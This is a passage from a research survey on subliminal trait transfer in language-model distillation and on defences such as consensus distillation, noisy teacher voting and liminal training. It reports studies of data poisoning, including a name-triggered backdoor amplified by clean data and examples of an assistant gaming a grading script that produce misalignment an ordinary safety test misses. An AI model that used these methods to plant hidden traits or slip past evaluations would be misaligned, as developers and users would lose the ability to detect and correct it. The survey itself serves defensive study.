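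With three bad teachers, the base-relative student gave bad advice in 2 of 80 answers (2.5%). It identified 86.7% of intents correctly, compared with 65.8% for the base model and between 85.3% and 87.2% for the teachers. The student therefore learned the wanted skill as well as its teachers had, while inheriting almost none of the bad advice that most of them gave.

The quorum of three worked when there were fewer than three bad teachers, but with three it produced almost as much bad advice as a bad teacher on its own. With one bad teacher, the minimum rule gave more bad answers than the quorum, as we would expect if that teacher lowered the probability of safe answers and rescaling then raised the probability of bad ones. But the counts are small, and the 80 answers came from only 16 questions.

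Consensus was not clearly better than merging when one teacher in four was bad, since merging gave 5 bad answers and the base-relative rule gave 3. The difference appears with more bad teachers. With three, the base-relative rule's rate of bad answers was 32.5 percentage points lower than merging's, with a 95% interval of 19 to 48 points.

Consensus sampling produced no bad advice in any panel when it was set to assume that only one teacher was safe, but it answered only one or two of the 80 medical questions. When it was set to assume three safe teachers, in the panel where that was true, it answered 78 and gave one piece of bad advice. The base-relative rule checks each token, so it can drop a disputed word without discarding the whole answer.

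All the teachers had learned the wanted skill from the same examples, so they could easily agree on it. The bad teachers also shared one dataset and differed only in their random seeds. Narang and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments do not show whether independently collected datasets are different enough for the method to work. A single supplier could also pose as several and create the agreement the method tests for.

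### A student that did worse than its teachers' joint answers

The student does not always match the text it learns from. In a separate experiment, five teachers trained on different parts of a dataset of bad medical advice, and a sixth trained on good advice. All six also learned the joke line. Under the base-relative rule, 5 of 320 medical answers gave bad advice, compared with 22 under the minimum rule, 28 with pooled training and 43 with merging. The student trained on the base-relative answers gave bad advice more often than those answers did, in 12 cases, but used the joke line less often, in 203 answers compared with 251.

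Narang and colleagues warn that differences in model and judge versions may explain part of the gap. Still, a developer cannot assume that a trait will be no more common in the student than in the jointly written text. A differential privacy guarantee on that text would also cover the student, because training on it is post-processing.

### Skills that only some teachers have

Requiring unanimity also removes useful behaviour that even one teacher lacks. When three of four datasets taught the joke line, the minimum rule never produced it. A quorum of three produced it in 104 of 128 answers, and its student in 115, without any of the four teachers' unwanted openings. The quorum has to be larger than the number of teachers that share any unwanted behaviour and no larger than the number that have the wanted one, and in practice the developer has to guess both numbers.

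A similar problem arises when teachers word the same thing differently. When one teacher wrote "Joke:" and the other "Humor:", the minimum rule kept either line in only 5 of 128 answers. Narang and colleagues addressed this with semantic smoothing. Each teacher drafts several short continuations, and a separate model measures how similar they are in meaning. If drafts from two teachers are similar, each teacher's probability for the first token of the other's draft is raised. Smoothing increased the count to 111 of 128.

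Smoothing would complicate a privacy guarantee, because PATE's analysis depends on each teacher changing only its own vote. With smoothing, one teacher's drafts can change all the other teachers' probabilities.

### When agreement is the warning sign

Consensus works only if the suppliers' unwanted effects differ. If one teacher wrote all the datasets, they would share its trait. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* uses this in a detection method called STIFLE, which fine-tunes the same base model separately on several datasets that one teacher wrote for different tasks, then compares the resulting weight changes.

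STIFLE assumes that each dataset uses the teacher's skills to a different degree, while the trait changes the weights by nearly the same amount every time. It therefore favours directions in which the average change is large relative to its variance across datasets. In tests on seven tasks with Qwen2.5-7B, amplifying the direction it found made the model mention the teacher's favourite animal in answers to unrelated questions. Removing the direction suppressed the preference with almost no effect on task performance. The developer must know which datasets came from the same teacher, but doesn't need to know the trait beforehand.

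### Teachers with different starting weights

In *Covert Trait Propagation Is Representation Alignment*, Chauhan and Shah (2026) found that extra teachers can block hidden transfer in small networks even when all the teachers have the trait. They used a version of the earlier handwritten-digit experiment, in which the student learns only to match the teacher's spare outputs on random noise. The trait is the ability to recognise digits.

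The student classified 64.3% of digits correctly when it had one teacher with the same starting weights. Chauhan and Shah then added teachers with different random starting weights and averaged all the teachers' spare outputs. The student's accuracy fell to 34.8% with two teachers, 24.3% with three and 19.8% with five. Random guessing would give 10%.

The averaged outputs still carried about as much information about the digits as a single teacher's, roughly 1.8 bits of a possible 3.3, but the student could no longer use it. Averaging also makes the outputs less varied, which might have weakened the training signal, so Chauhan and Shah scaled them back up. Accuracy with five teachers then fell further, to about 14%.

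Their explanation is that networks with different starting weights encode the same skill in incompatible ways. The earlier two-weight model shows how this can happen. It outputs a + b, and the trait grows with b. The student and the first teacher both start with a and b at 0. Learning the trait raises the teacher's b to 0.1, which raises its output to 0.1 as well.

Suppose a second teacher started at a = −0.3 and also learned the trait, so that its b is 0.1 and its output is −0.2. The teachers' average output is then −0.05, and the student's first step towards it lowers both of the student's weights, moving it away from a trait that both teachers have. If the second teacher had also started at a = 0, the average would be 0.1 and the student would move towards the trait, as it would with one teacher.

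The benefit in the digit experiment therefore came from the mismatch in starting weights, and adding fine-tuned copies of one base model would not reproduce it. With such copies as teachers, the student's first step follows the average of their weight changes. A trait that all the teachers share keeps its full strength in that average, while a trait held by one of m teachers keeps 1/m of its strength. Every teacher and student in Narang and colleagues' training experiments started from the same base model, so the protection in those experiments came from disagreement between teachers with different traits.

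Chauhan and Shah suggest training on several teachers as a practical defence, but they have not tested it in a realistic pipeline or checked whether it preserves wanted skills. Evidence from language models is mixed on how much different starting weights help. Blank and colleagues trained Qwen students on numbers from OLMo teachers with a preference for cats, dogs or tigers, then swapped the roles. None of the six preferences transferred meaningfully, and the largest increase, for dogs, was from 11.9% to 13.2%.

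*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* found weaker but real transfer between small models that started from different random weights. It compared students under many training settings and counted those whose preference exceeded that of every control. 97% of students passed this test when they shared a base model with their teacher, and the median gain among those that passed was 35.3 percentage points. When the starting weights and training data order both differed, 19% passed, with a median gain of 0.8 points. Some of the strongest transfers between different models came after long training that also damaged the student's general language ability.

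In the same small models, the frequency of each number carried much of the signal. The researchers replaced the teachers' numbers with random ones drawn with the same frequencies as the teachers' first numbers, ignoring the prompt and the order. Students still acquired 40% to 92% of the original preference in one model family and 5% to 36% in another. In larger, instruction-trained models, shuffling had largely destroyed the signal. When frequencies do carry the signal, it resembles the small shift between 4 and 7 that can survive a vote among evenly split teachers.

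### The missing test with noise

None of these experiments adds calibrated noise to the teachers' combined output or reports an epsilon. Multi-Source Consensus Distillation samples its tokens at random, but random sampling gives a useful differential privacy guarantee only if no single teacher can change a token's probability by much. Under the minimum rule, one teacher can reduce that probability from near certainty to almost zero. Under the base-relative rule, one dissenting teacher can cancel a change that all the others support.

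No study published by early December 2026 appears to combine several teachers' outputs using calibrated noise, report an epsilon and measure a behavioural trait in the student. The closest work covers only part of this. *DP-OPD* (2026) adds differential privacy to distillation in which the student writes the text and a teacher scores it. Its guarantee covers individual training examples, so it does not limit the traits the student inherits from the teacher.

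Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani add calibrated noise to votes among language models, but they do not state an epsilon or train a student. When each of their 128 models voted for its most likely token, the vote was unanimous 83.4% of the time, and unanimous votes received no noise. The method would therefore not filter out a trait that all 128 models expressed in the same words.

Adding noise to the votes of Narang and colleagues' panels would not fill the gap, because the panels are too small. Suppose four teachers all choose the same one of two tokens, and the developer adds Laplace noise. The token no teacher chose would still win 13.5% of the time at an epsilon of 1 per vote, and 45% of the time, which is close to chance, at an epsilon of 0.1.

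Averaging clipped scores would not avoid the problem either. With the clipping and temperature that Amin and colleagues used, writing the 4,416 answers in the panda and eagle experiment at a total epsilon of 3 would take about 3,400 teachers, even if each answer had only 30 tokens.

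## Experiments that dilute or perturb one teacher's data

A vote with a useful amount of noise needs hundreds or thousands of teachers, and many developers have only one. They can mix that teacher's text with other text, add randomness, or limit how much training changes the student. All of these can weaken a trait, but experimenters have also found conditions in which they strengthen it.

### Replacing part of the data

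Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, tested dilution on the standard number sequences. They took 10,000 sequences from a copy of Qwen2.5-7B that had been told to love cats, dogs, eagles or owls, and replaced a varying fraction with either random numbers or sequences from an unbiased copy of the same model. The student's preference for the animal generally weakened as they replaced more of the biased sequences. Eagles were an exception, because students tended to answer "Qwen" when asked for their favourite animal.

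The total stayed at 10,000, so each added clean sequence replaced a biased one. The curves therefore combine the effect of a smaller biased share with the effect of fewer biased examples, and Dong and colleagues had already found that fewer examples transmit less.

The study was mainly about detection, and Hu and colleagues' method, SALVE, looks for the system prompt that makes a dataset most probable. It first optimises a block of artificial token vectors in place of the system prompt, then asks the model to put them into words and keeps the wordings that best predict the data. On undiluted data, 18 of 20 recovered prompts named the animal, so SALVE partly succeeded where earlier detectors had failed. On diluted data, it began to name the animal at about the same mixtures that made the student begin to favour it. It was much less reliable when the teacher's bias came from a steering vector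 instead of a prompt.

SALVE also recovered traits from datasets that had not changed the student. Hu and colleagues then changed the student's training by either adding 16 meaningless tokens to its system prompt or training only its embedding matrix, which turns tokens into vectors. Both changes made the trait appear in Llama students that had shown almost none of it. So even if a developer dilutes a dataset until one student shows no sign of a trait, another student may still acquire it from the same data.

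### When clean data creates a backdoor

*Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) kept the number of biased examples fixed and added clean ones. The teacher was Qwen3-8B, instructed to answer only in German. It continued number lists for a user called Michael, and a filter kept only lists of integers, so the data contained no German. For the clean examples, a copy of the model without that instruction continued lists for users with other names or no name.

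A student trained on 5,000 of the German teacher's lists never answered in German. A student trained on the same 5,000 lists plus 100,000 clean ones answered in German on 72.0% of ordinary questions that mentioned Michael, and on none of the others. The table shows this rate for each mixture. The runs in the last two rows used five passes over the data instead of ten.

| Lists from the German teacher | Other data | German answers to Michael |
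|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | None | 0% |
| 100,000 | None | At most 4.0% |
| 5,000 | 100,000 clean lists | 72.0% |
| 500 | 100,000 clean lists | 18.0% |
| 400 | 100,000 clean lists | 0% |
| 10,000 | 20,000 clean lists | 33.6% |
| 10,000 | 20,000 ordinary instructions | 0% |

Longer training does not explain the effect. Students trained on the 5,000 lists alone, for as many steps as those trained on the largest mixture, still gave no German answers.

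With the training set fixed at 30,000 lists, the rate was 0% both when all the lists were clean and when the German teacher had written all of them. It peaked at 58.7% when the German teacher had written 30% of them. A second set of runs averaged 36.7% at that share and peaked when the share was 35%, so the height and position of the peak are uncertain. The same rise and fall appeared with Gemma students and with teachers that answered in Spanish or French.

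The effect depends on a trigger, here the name Michael, that appears in the teacher's examples but not in the clean ones. When Clarke and colleagues removed the names from every example, the German answers disappeared in all nine settings they tried, including some where the rate had exceeded 90%. Nothing in Hu and colleagues' prompts marked the biased sequences, which probably explains why dilution only weakened the trait in their experiments.

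Harmful behaviour can follow the same pattern. In another experiment, the poisoned examples showed an assistant gaming a grading script under a system prompt that asked it to. Students trained only on these examples gave misaligned answers to 6.7% of test questions under that prompt, compared with 4.3% for the untrained model. When the examples made up only 20% of the data, the rate rose to 15.7%. Under a normal assistant prompt, the rate stayed close to the untrained model's, so an ordinary safety test would have missed the change.

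### Why the trigger matters

In the German teacher's lists, the number task and the name Michael always occur together, so the student could link German to either. If it links German to the number task, the effect doesn't show in ordinary conversation, because the test questions don't ask for numbers. Clean lists contain the task without the German influence, which makes the name a better explanation for the German than the task.

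Clarke and colleagues describe this with ridge regression, a form of line-fitting that penalises large coefficients. Let x be the part of the trait that the student attributes to the task and y the part it attributes to the trigger. With n poisoned examples and m clean ones of exactly the same kind, the model amounts to choosing x and y to minimise

n(1 − x − y)² + (a + m)x² + c·y².

The first term is the error on the poisoned examples, where x and y should add up to 1. The clean examples contribute mx², because on them x should be 0. The constants a and c set the penalty for moving away from the original model. A name is a much weaker feature than a whole task, so relying on it takes a larger coefficient, and c is much larger than a. An ordinary question that mentions Michael brings out only y, which works out as

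y = 1 / (1 + c/n + c/(a + m)).

Clarke and colleagues illustrate the formula with a = 50 and c = 1,500. The value of y is about 3% for 5,000 poisoned examples alone, and adding 100,000 clean examples raises it to 76%. The formula multiplies m by a similarity between 0 and 1 when the clean data resembles the poisoned task less closely. Unrelated data has a similarity of 0, so y stays at about 3%, in line with the last row of the table.

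The formula matches the general shape of the results but not all the details. For a fixed total and perfectly matched tasks, it puts the peak near a 50% share, higher than the 30% to 35% in the experiments. A similarity of about 0.2 would move the predicted peak to 30%. The formula also predicts that poisoned examples alone never transmit much, but Gemma students trained only on poisoned examples began to learn the trait at about 50,000 examples and answered Michael in German every time after 200,000.

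### Why a small share is no bound

The 5,000 lists had a strong effect when they made up 4.8% of the largest mixture, the share that one of 21 equal suppliers would have, but no effect when they were the whole dataset. Limiting each supplier's share therefore does not limit what the student learns from that supplier. The minimum of about 500 poisoned examples isn't a safe level either, because it appeared to change with the batch size (the number of examples in each training step).

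A differential privacy guarantee avoids this problem because it holds no matter what fixed data the developer adds. Suppose a noisy vote had produced the 5,000 lists, and the German teacher was one voter among many ordinary teachers. The 100,000 clean lists would be the same with or without that teacher. If students trained without the German teacher's vote answered Michael in German 0.1% of the time, at an epsilon of 1 per teacher, students trained with its vote would do so at most 0.27% of the time, plus delta.

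Voting should also make such triggers less common, because all the teachers answer the same prompts and no name or template marks the rows that one of them wrote. Triggers are more likely in data pooled from specialised models. Clarke and colleagues warn that if one specialist has an unwanted trait, its subject could act as the trigger while the other models supply the clean data, so the student might show the trait only on that subject. They suggest removing templates and tags that identify a source before mixing the data, but have not tested this.

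A vote would not help if most of the teachers showed the same trait on the same prompts. The released text would then contain both the trait and its trigger, and clean text added later could strengthen the link between them. A developer should therefore test the student trained on the full mixture, using prompts that resemble each part of it. Testing the voted text alone could miss the effect.

### Noise in the weights

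*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* reports an experiment in which noise made transfer stronger. The researchers added Gaussian noise to the weights of Gemma 2B and Llama-3.1-8B, then used each noisy copy as both teacher and student. The noise was 10% of the standard deviation of each weight matrix for Gemma and 15% for Llama, about the most they could add with the models still able to follow instructions. They added no noise to Llama's attention weights.

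The student's animal preference shifted 1.9 times as much for Gemma and 1.3 times as much for Llama. A workshop abstract of the same study gives factors of 2.7 and 1.8, so the size of the effect is less certain than its direction.

The researchers conclude that hidden signals travel largely through meaningless connections in the network, and that the noise creates more of them. The earlier two-weight model shows why more connections could help the trait transfer. Suppose the output on a harmless prompt is now a + kb, where k is an accidental connection between the trait weight b and that output. Learning the trait raises the teacher's b to 0.1, which changes its output by 0.1k. A training step of size 0.5 then raises the student's b by 0.05k². This is positive whether k is positive or negative, so any accidental connection helps transfer the trait as long as both models share it.

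If the teacher and student had separate noise, the connection would be k in one and h in the other. The trait would then move the student's b by 0.05kh, which is negative as often as it is positive. Separate noise might weaken transfer, much as different starting weights do, but the researchers did not test this.

In noisy voting, by contrast, the developer draws new noise for each vote, and the student has no copy of it. The amount of noise depends on how much one teacher can change the count. In the weight experiment, a single teacher wrote every token, and nothing limited its influence. The result therefore shows that noise alone does not protect the student, but it is not evidence against noisy voting.

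Ordinary random sampling does not reliably protect the student either. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) varied the teacher's sampling temperature. A preference for cats passed on best when the teacher always chose its most likely token, while a preference for eagles passed on better at higher temperatures. Sampling protects privacy in Amin and colleagues' method because each prompt is one of about 250. Under the same settings, a lone teacher's scores could raise a token's probability by a factor of up to e^10, or about 22,000.

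Random filler can even act as clean data. Clarke and colleagues mixed 15,000 lists from the German teacher with 15,000 lists of random integers. Gemma students trained on this mix had German answer rates of 38% to 46% on prompts that mentioned Michael, compared with 0% without the filler. Qwen students showed no consistent rise. None of these experiments added a measured amount of noise to one teacher's tokens and checked how much of the trait the student still inherited.

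### Keeping the student close to its base model

A developer can also constrain the student's training instead of changing the data. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called liminal training, which adds a penalty based on the KL divergence between the student's token probabilities and the base model's. The penalty has full weight during the first of three passes over the data, then falls steadily to zero.

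Across five models, ordinary training on number sequences raised the average probability of naming the teacher's favourite animal by 3.0 percentage points, and liminal training raised it by 0.2. When students trained on the teacher's worked solutions to mathematics problems, ordinary training raised the probability by 3.32 points and liminal training by 0.85. Liminal training on these solutions improved scores on a mathematics test by 22.2 points, almost as much as the 23.0 points from ordinary training.

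The effects of liminal training varied widely between models. Llama-3-8B gained 7.3 points less in mathematics than it did under ordinary training. Gemma-3-4B kept its full mathematics gain, but its preference for the animals still rose by 4.14 points, compared with 13.32 under ordinary training.

In another test, a teacher wrote its mathematical solutions in French, and the student then answered questions in English. The table compares the effects of applying the penalty at different times. The French rates are averages over all of training.

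| Training | Answers in French | Mathematics score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.5% | 29.3% |
| No penalty | 74.6% | 59.1% |
| Liminal training | 5.5% | 51.8% |
| Penalty in the first pass only | 7.3% | 56.4% |
| Penalty in the last pass only | 39.1% | 42.0% |
| Constant penalty | 4.3% | 38.2% |

Applying the restraint early worked best, apparently because it is easier to stop a student from acquiring a trait than to remove one later. But the French was visible in the training data, so the test provides little evidence about hidden signals. Yanagisawa and colleagues could not reliably transmit misalignment when they tried, so the method remains untested on the traits that matter most. It also requires an extra pass through the model at each training step to compute the base model's probabilities.

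### When restraint strengthens a trait

Two months later, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) reported in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* that other kinds of constraint had the opposite effect. They trained students on 25,800 number sequences from a teacher model with a preference for cats. A student named cats as its favourite animal 3% of the time when training could change all its weights, and 87% of the time when training was restricted to the smallest possible low-rank update.

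Penalising large updates had a similar effect. With 10,000 sequences, a student with a fairly large low-rank update (rank 128) never named cats, but it named them about 80% of the time after the researchers added a penalty. They explain that limiting the update favours simple changes to the model, such as a favourite animal. More complex traits may need looser limits. For example, the French backdoor from Dubiński and colleagues transferred best with updates of rank 3 to 8.

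The two results may differ because the penalties act on different things. Liminal training penalises changes in the student's predictions on the training text, so at first it discourages the student from learning the hidden pattern. A penalty on the weights still lets the student learn the pattern if it does so in a simple way.

This can't be the whole explanation. Feng and colleagues also tested a pull towards the original model's probabilities in preference training, where the student learns from pairs of better and worse answers, and a stronger pull increased transfer there too. They also chose the learning rate that gave the most transfer in each case, while Yanagisawa and colleagues used one fixed rate and at most 7,500 examples. No one has tested whether liminal training still works under the conditions most favourable to the trait.

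### One direction and the choice of optimiser

Blank and colleagues traced transfer mainly to one steering direction. They also found that Adam, the usual optimiser, installs this direction in the student, while plain gradient descent does not, even when both fit the training data about equally well.

Blank and colleagues traced the difference to the gradients. Training on the teacher's numbers pushes the student slightly but consistently along the steering direction. A small fraction of the weights have much larger gradients, which dominate the update in plain gradient descent and overwhelm this weak push. Adam reduces their influence by rescaling the update for each weight separately. When the researchers froze the 10% of weights that Adam scales down most and gave all the others the same scale, the trait transferred without Adam.

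Later work weakened the case for switching to plain gradient descent as an easy defence. Feng and colleagues transmitted the cat preference with plain gradient descent, using a much higher learning rate and 100,000 different examples. With the same number of training steps on 10,000 repeated examples, the trait did not transfer. Clarke and colleagues, by contrast, saw no German answers from students trained with plain gradient descent. The protection seems to depend on the task and the amount of data.

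Studies also disagree about whether traits transfer when all the weights are trained. Nief and colleagues found no transfer and concluded that subliminal learning is an artefact of low-rank training, but Feng and colleagues found strong transfer with 500,000 examples. Nief and colleagues also found that very low ranks transmit little, which Feng and colleagues traced to the use of one learning rate for every rank. When Feng and colleagues tuned the rate separately for each rank, the lowest ranks transmitted simple preferences best.

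Removing one direction from the student would also be an unreliable defence. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* reports that students of prompted teachers did not imitate a steering vector, and that training only such a vector on the teachers' data did not transmit the preference. Blank and colleagues, whose main experiments used different models, found that restoring the original model's value along the student's direction removed just over half of the trait.

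The gradient result suggests that fresh noise in each vote may not hide a trait that most teachers share, because random errors partly cancel over many examples while even a weak push in a constant direction adds up. The choice of optimiser, rank or penalty can change how often the student shows the trait, but it doesn't affect the privacy guarantee for one teacher.

For the same reason, a developer can add liminal training to a noisy vote without using any more of the privacy budget, as long as the base model and the settings do not depend on the teachers' unreleased outputs. Adding it could help because the vote limits only what a few teachers contribute, while liminal training's penalty discourages any move away from the base model, even one that all the teachers support. But the penalty would also preserve any unwanted trait the base model already has. None of these experiments trained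 a student on voted text.

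## Measured costs in accuracy, diversity and computation

Noisy voting reduces accuracy and variety and adds computing time. Researchers have measured all three effects, mostly to learn the drawbacks of protecting people's records. Some of their figures also hold for teachers, but most of the figures for text do not.

### Early results on images

The oldest results are the most encouraging. In Papernot and colleagues' 2016 experiment with 100 labels, the student classified 98.0% of digits correctly at an epsilon of 2.04 and a delta of 0.00001, compared with 99.2% for a model trained without privacy protection. The table shows their 2018 results with Confident-GNMax, which skips inputs on which the teachers disagree. The Glyph task sorts images of printed characters into 150 classes, and some of its training labels are wrong.

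| Task | Teachers | Labels released | Epsilon | Delta | Student accuracy | Accuracy without privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 250 | 286 | 1.97 | 10⁻⁵ | 98.5% | 99.2% |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 250 | 3,098 | 4.96 | 10⁻⁶ | 91.6% | 92.8% |
| Glyph | 5,000 | 10,762 | 2.03 | 10⁻⁸ | 75.5% | 82.2% |

Privacy protection lowered accuracy by about one percentage point on the two easier tasks and by nearly seven on Glyph. These results are eight years old and come from small images with one correct label each, so they are a poor guide to results on text.

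The accuracies apply to teachers, because PATE's proof lets a whole teacher change, but the data-dependent epsilons do not. The noise in the answers had a standard deviation of 40 votes for the digits and house numbers and 100 for Glyph. Under the Gaussian formula, one bad teacher could raise an unwanted behaviour from an average rate of 12% to at most 28% in the digit student, 61% in the Glyph student and 79% in the house-number student. The agreement checks would raise these limits slightly.

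### Accuracy and volume for text

Amin and colleagues report that earlier methods for generating private text from prompts produced fewer than ten examples at a reasonable epsilon. That is enough to fill a prompt but not to train a model. Their method produced 2,500 film reviews from a dataset of 25,000 at an epsilon of 1, and 200,000 business reviews from a dataset of 560,000 at an epsilon of 10. The settings they recommend use a delta of one in a million.

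The test of the synthetic text was how well a small GPT-3 model labeled real items when given synthetic examples in its prompt. The news dataset has 120,000 training articles, and the film dataset has 2,953 queries. Each score is an average over three draws of examples, with 250 test items.

| Examples in the prompt | News topics | Film genres |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.8% | 29.6% |
| 64 real | 84.7% | 56.4% |
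| 64 synthetic, no privacy limit | 77.5% | 56.4% |
| 64 synthetic, epsilon 1 | 78.7% | 51.6% |

On news topics, accuracy fell because imitations written by a two-billion-parameter model replaced real articles, and the privacy limit added no measurable loss. On film genres, the limit lowered accuracy by about five points, but the score with real examples varied by about that much between draws.

Amin and colleagues also trained small BERT classifiers on the synthetic text. These did about as well as, or better than, classifiers trained on text from a generator with all its weights privately fine-tuned, but worse than classifiers that used the best private fine-tuning methods.

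Quality falls more for text with a strict format. The same researchers generated film records in JSON, a structured data format, from 27,412 real ones at an epsilon of 1. At a sampling temperature of 2, 80.6% of the outputs were well-formed. At 2.5, which allows more text for the same privacy loss, only 4.9% were. Taking predictable tokens from the public model raised the well-formed share at temperature 2 to 95.5% and the number of records from about 94 to 893. This improvement is less useful for limiting inherited traits, because the tokens from the public model bypass the vote.

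Ponomareva and colleagues say that private prompting typically yields about 25 texts of 200 tokens for every 1,000 private records, at an epsilon of 10. They recommend private fine-tuning to anyone with enough data and computing power, because it gives the best quality and the fine-tuned model can then generate unlimited text.

### How much the private text adds

Privately generated text can look good simply because the public model writes well. MAUVE, a common quality measure, compares the overall distribution of synthetic texts with that of real ones, and higher scores mean a closer match. *InvisibleInk* reports MAUVE scores for 1,000 synthetic hospital discharge summaries at a delta of one in a million, and for text the model generated without access to any private summaries.

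| Method | Private prompts per token | Epsilon 1 | Epsilon 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public model only | 0 | 68.6% | 68.6% |
| *InvisibleInk* | 7 | 66.9% | 72.0% |
| *InvisibleInk* | 31 | 69.2% | 75.0% |
| Amin and colleagues' method | 127 | No text | 70.1% |

At an epsilon of 1, the private summaries made no measurable difference. A student trained on that text would inherit little from the private prompts, mainly because little of their content reached the text. Using 31 prompts at an epsilon of 10 raised the score by about six points. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the older method, whose designers used batches of about 250, although the experimenters partly compensated by understating the noise it needed.

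A classifier trained on poor synthetic text can still be fairly accurate on some tasks. In the same work, the experimenters generated 500 business reviews at an epsilon of 10 and trained a classifier on them to sort real reviews into 50 combinations of rating and business type. It was right 33.0% of the time with *InvisibleInk* and seven prompts, 29.4% with Amin and colleagues' method and 127 prompts, and only 7.4% with AdaPMixED. Yet the classifier trained on AdaPMixED's reviews, which averaged 30 tokens or fewer, still picked the right business type out of ten 56.8% of the time, apparently because a few keywords were enough.

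Ponomareva and colleagues report that synthetic text from earlier private prompting represented the original data poorly, and that grouping similar records in a batch, as in Amin and colleagues' later work on clustering, improved this. In tests on reviews and news at epsilons of 3 and 10, Amin and colleagues found that taking the median of the scores gave text at least as good as averaging them. Grouping would be harder with a fixed panel of teachers, because sorting 1,000 teachers into 60 topics would leave about 17 to vote on each.

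### Using the budget on summaries of the data

A newer approach uses the privacy budget before generating any synthetic text. In *Guided Diffusion for Trustworthy Synthetic Text Generation*, Pang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) turn each private text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They group similar embeddings and release a noisy average for each group. A public diffusion language model, which fills in a whole passage over many rounds instead of writing from left to right, then writes texts whose embeddings are close to these averages. Writing more text is post-processing of the noisy averages, so it uses no more of the budget.

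One experiment used 75,316 medical abstracts to generate 2,000 synthetic ones at an epsilon of 1 and a delta of one in a million. A small model trained on the synthetic abstracts correctly predicted the next token in real abstracts 32.7% of the time, compared with 34.6% for one trained on the real data. Relaxing epsilon to 4 changed the result by at most 0.2 percentage points, so noise was not the main source of error.

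Some of these abstracts may have been in the diffusion model's training data, so Pang and colleagues also used peer reviews published after the models' release, and trained a classifier to predict each review's score. On a measure that weights all five scores equally, the classifier reached 24.9% with one diffusion model and 28.7% with another. Private fine-tuning of the same two models gave 20.1% and 29.2%.

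This is a strong result for an epsilon of 1, but the epsilon protects one abstract or review, not everything that one teacher wrote.

### What voting does to less common answers

Voting exaggerates the teachers' preference for the most common answer. Suppose each of 1,000 teachers gives one word a probability of 40% and another 20%, and spreads the rest thinly over many words. If the teachers vote independently, the two words get about 400 and 200 votes. Under Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 40, the second word wins less than 0.1% of the time, although each teacher would choose it 20% of the time, so a student trained on the results would almost never see it.

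Hot PATE's shared random numbers fix much of this. In the experiment about edible numbers, Cohen and colleagues measured coverage, the share of all votes that went to numbers whose vote counts were above a given threshold. With 10,000 teachers and 100 edible numbers, shared randomness reached 20% coverage at a threshold of 2,000 votes. Independent voting needed a threshold of 250 or lower to reach the same coverage. They count this as an eightfold saving in privacy budget, because the threshold a method needs is roughly proportional to 1/ε.

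The gap between shared randomness and independent voting was just as clear when 512 teachers wrote instructions. At a threshold of half the votes, a range of opening words passed under shared randomness, but only one passed under independent voting. For one half-finished instruction, independent voting produced no word once the threshold exceeded 17% of the votes. Both tests used thresholds in place of noise, so neither has a measured epsilon or delta.

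### Groups that lose more accuracy

Noise can also increase error more for some groups of people than for others. In *A Fairness Analysis on Private Aggregation of Teacher Ensembles*, Tran, Dinh and colleagues (2021) compared students trained on noisy votes with students trained on the same votes without noise. They measured how much the noise increased each group's average error, using standard datasets on income, credit cards, bank marketing and Parkinson's disease.

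Close votes are the main cause. With two labels, a gap of g votes and Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ on each count, the noise changes the winning label with probability

1 − Φ(g/(√2 σ)).

In one setting, with 150 teachers and a noise standard deviation (σ) of 50, the noise has a 1.7% chance of changing the winning label when the vote is unanimous, but a 42% chance when the vote is 82 to 68. People whose cases are hard to classify therefore get far more wrong labels, and a group with many such people loses more accuracy.

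Wrong labels also matter more for some people than others. For logistic regression, a simple kind of classifier, Tran and colleagues proved that the noise moves the student's weights by an average distance of at most

(1/(mλ)) · Σ pₓ‖x‖.

Here m is the number of public examples, λ is the strength of a penalty on large weights, pₓ is the chance that noise changes the label of example x, and ‖x‖ is the norm of its feature vector. People with extreme feature values therefore contribute more to this limit, and they tended to lose more accuracy in the experiments.

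Larger ensembles and a stronger penalty both narrowed the gap between groups but eventually reduced overall accuracy. Giving the student the noisy share of votes for every label, instead of only the winning label, narrowed the gap with no apparent loss of accuracy.

Soft labels of this kind have the same worst-case privacy loss as a single winning label, so the limit on one teacher's influence stays the same. But data-dependent accounting, which can lower the calculated loss, applies only when the vote releases just the winner. Soft labels also give the student more information about what the teachers have in common. Askin and colleagues found that students inherited more misalignment when they matched a teacher's full probabilities, so soft labels might pass on a shared trait more strongly.

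Tran and colleagues warn that skipping close votes could be unfair in another way, because it may remove some kinds of people from the student's training data, but they did not test this.

### Skills that only a few teachers have

The trait bound covers every set of possible students, so it limits the transfer of a useful skill in the same way it limits the transfer of a preference for owls. Suppose only one teacher can answer questions about maritime law, and a student trained without it gets 2% of them right. At an epsilon of 1, adding that teacher can raise the student's average score to at most 5.4%, plus delta.

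At an epsilon of 0.1 per teacher, raising the score from 2% to 50% would take at least 33 teachers with the skill. This holds however the noise is chosen, because any procedure that let one teacher pass on a rare skill would break the guarantee. Narang and colleagues' minimum rule had a similar effect without noise.

How the developer divides the training data matters a great deal. Cohen and colleagues distinguish panels in which every teacher has a random share of the data from panels in which each teacher represents one user or a narrow group. Random division gives every teacher some training in each skill, so the teachers agree easily, but it also lets a bad supplier influence every vote. Giving each supplier its own teacher limits a bad supplier to one vote, but it does the same to anything useful that only one supplier offers.

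A developer could train the student separately on the maritime-law teacher's text. This would teach the skill, but the noisy vote would no longer limit what else the student learns from that teacher.

### Computing cost

Generating each token takes one model evaluation per teacher, plus one more if the method also uses a public model. A panel of 1,000 teachers therefore needs 300 million evaluations to write 300,000 tokens, compared with 300,000 for a single model. *InvisibleInk* matches the quality of Amin and colleagues' method with about an eighth as many prompts per token.

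When the teachers are 1,000 prompts to one model, the expense is manageable. At the price Cohen and colleagues cite, about one US dollar per million tokens, the 300 million evaluations would cost roughly $300. This assumes that the system stores its intermediate results for each prompt and processes only the newest token each time. Amin and colleagues note that such storage was useless in an earlier method, which drew a new random set of prompts for every token.

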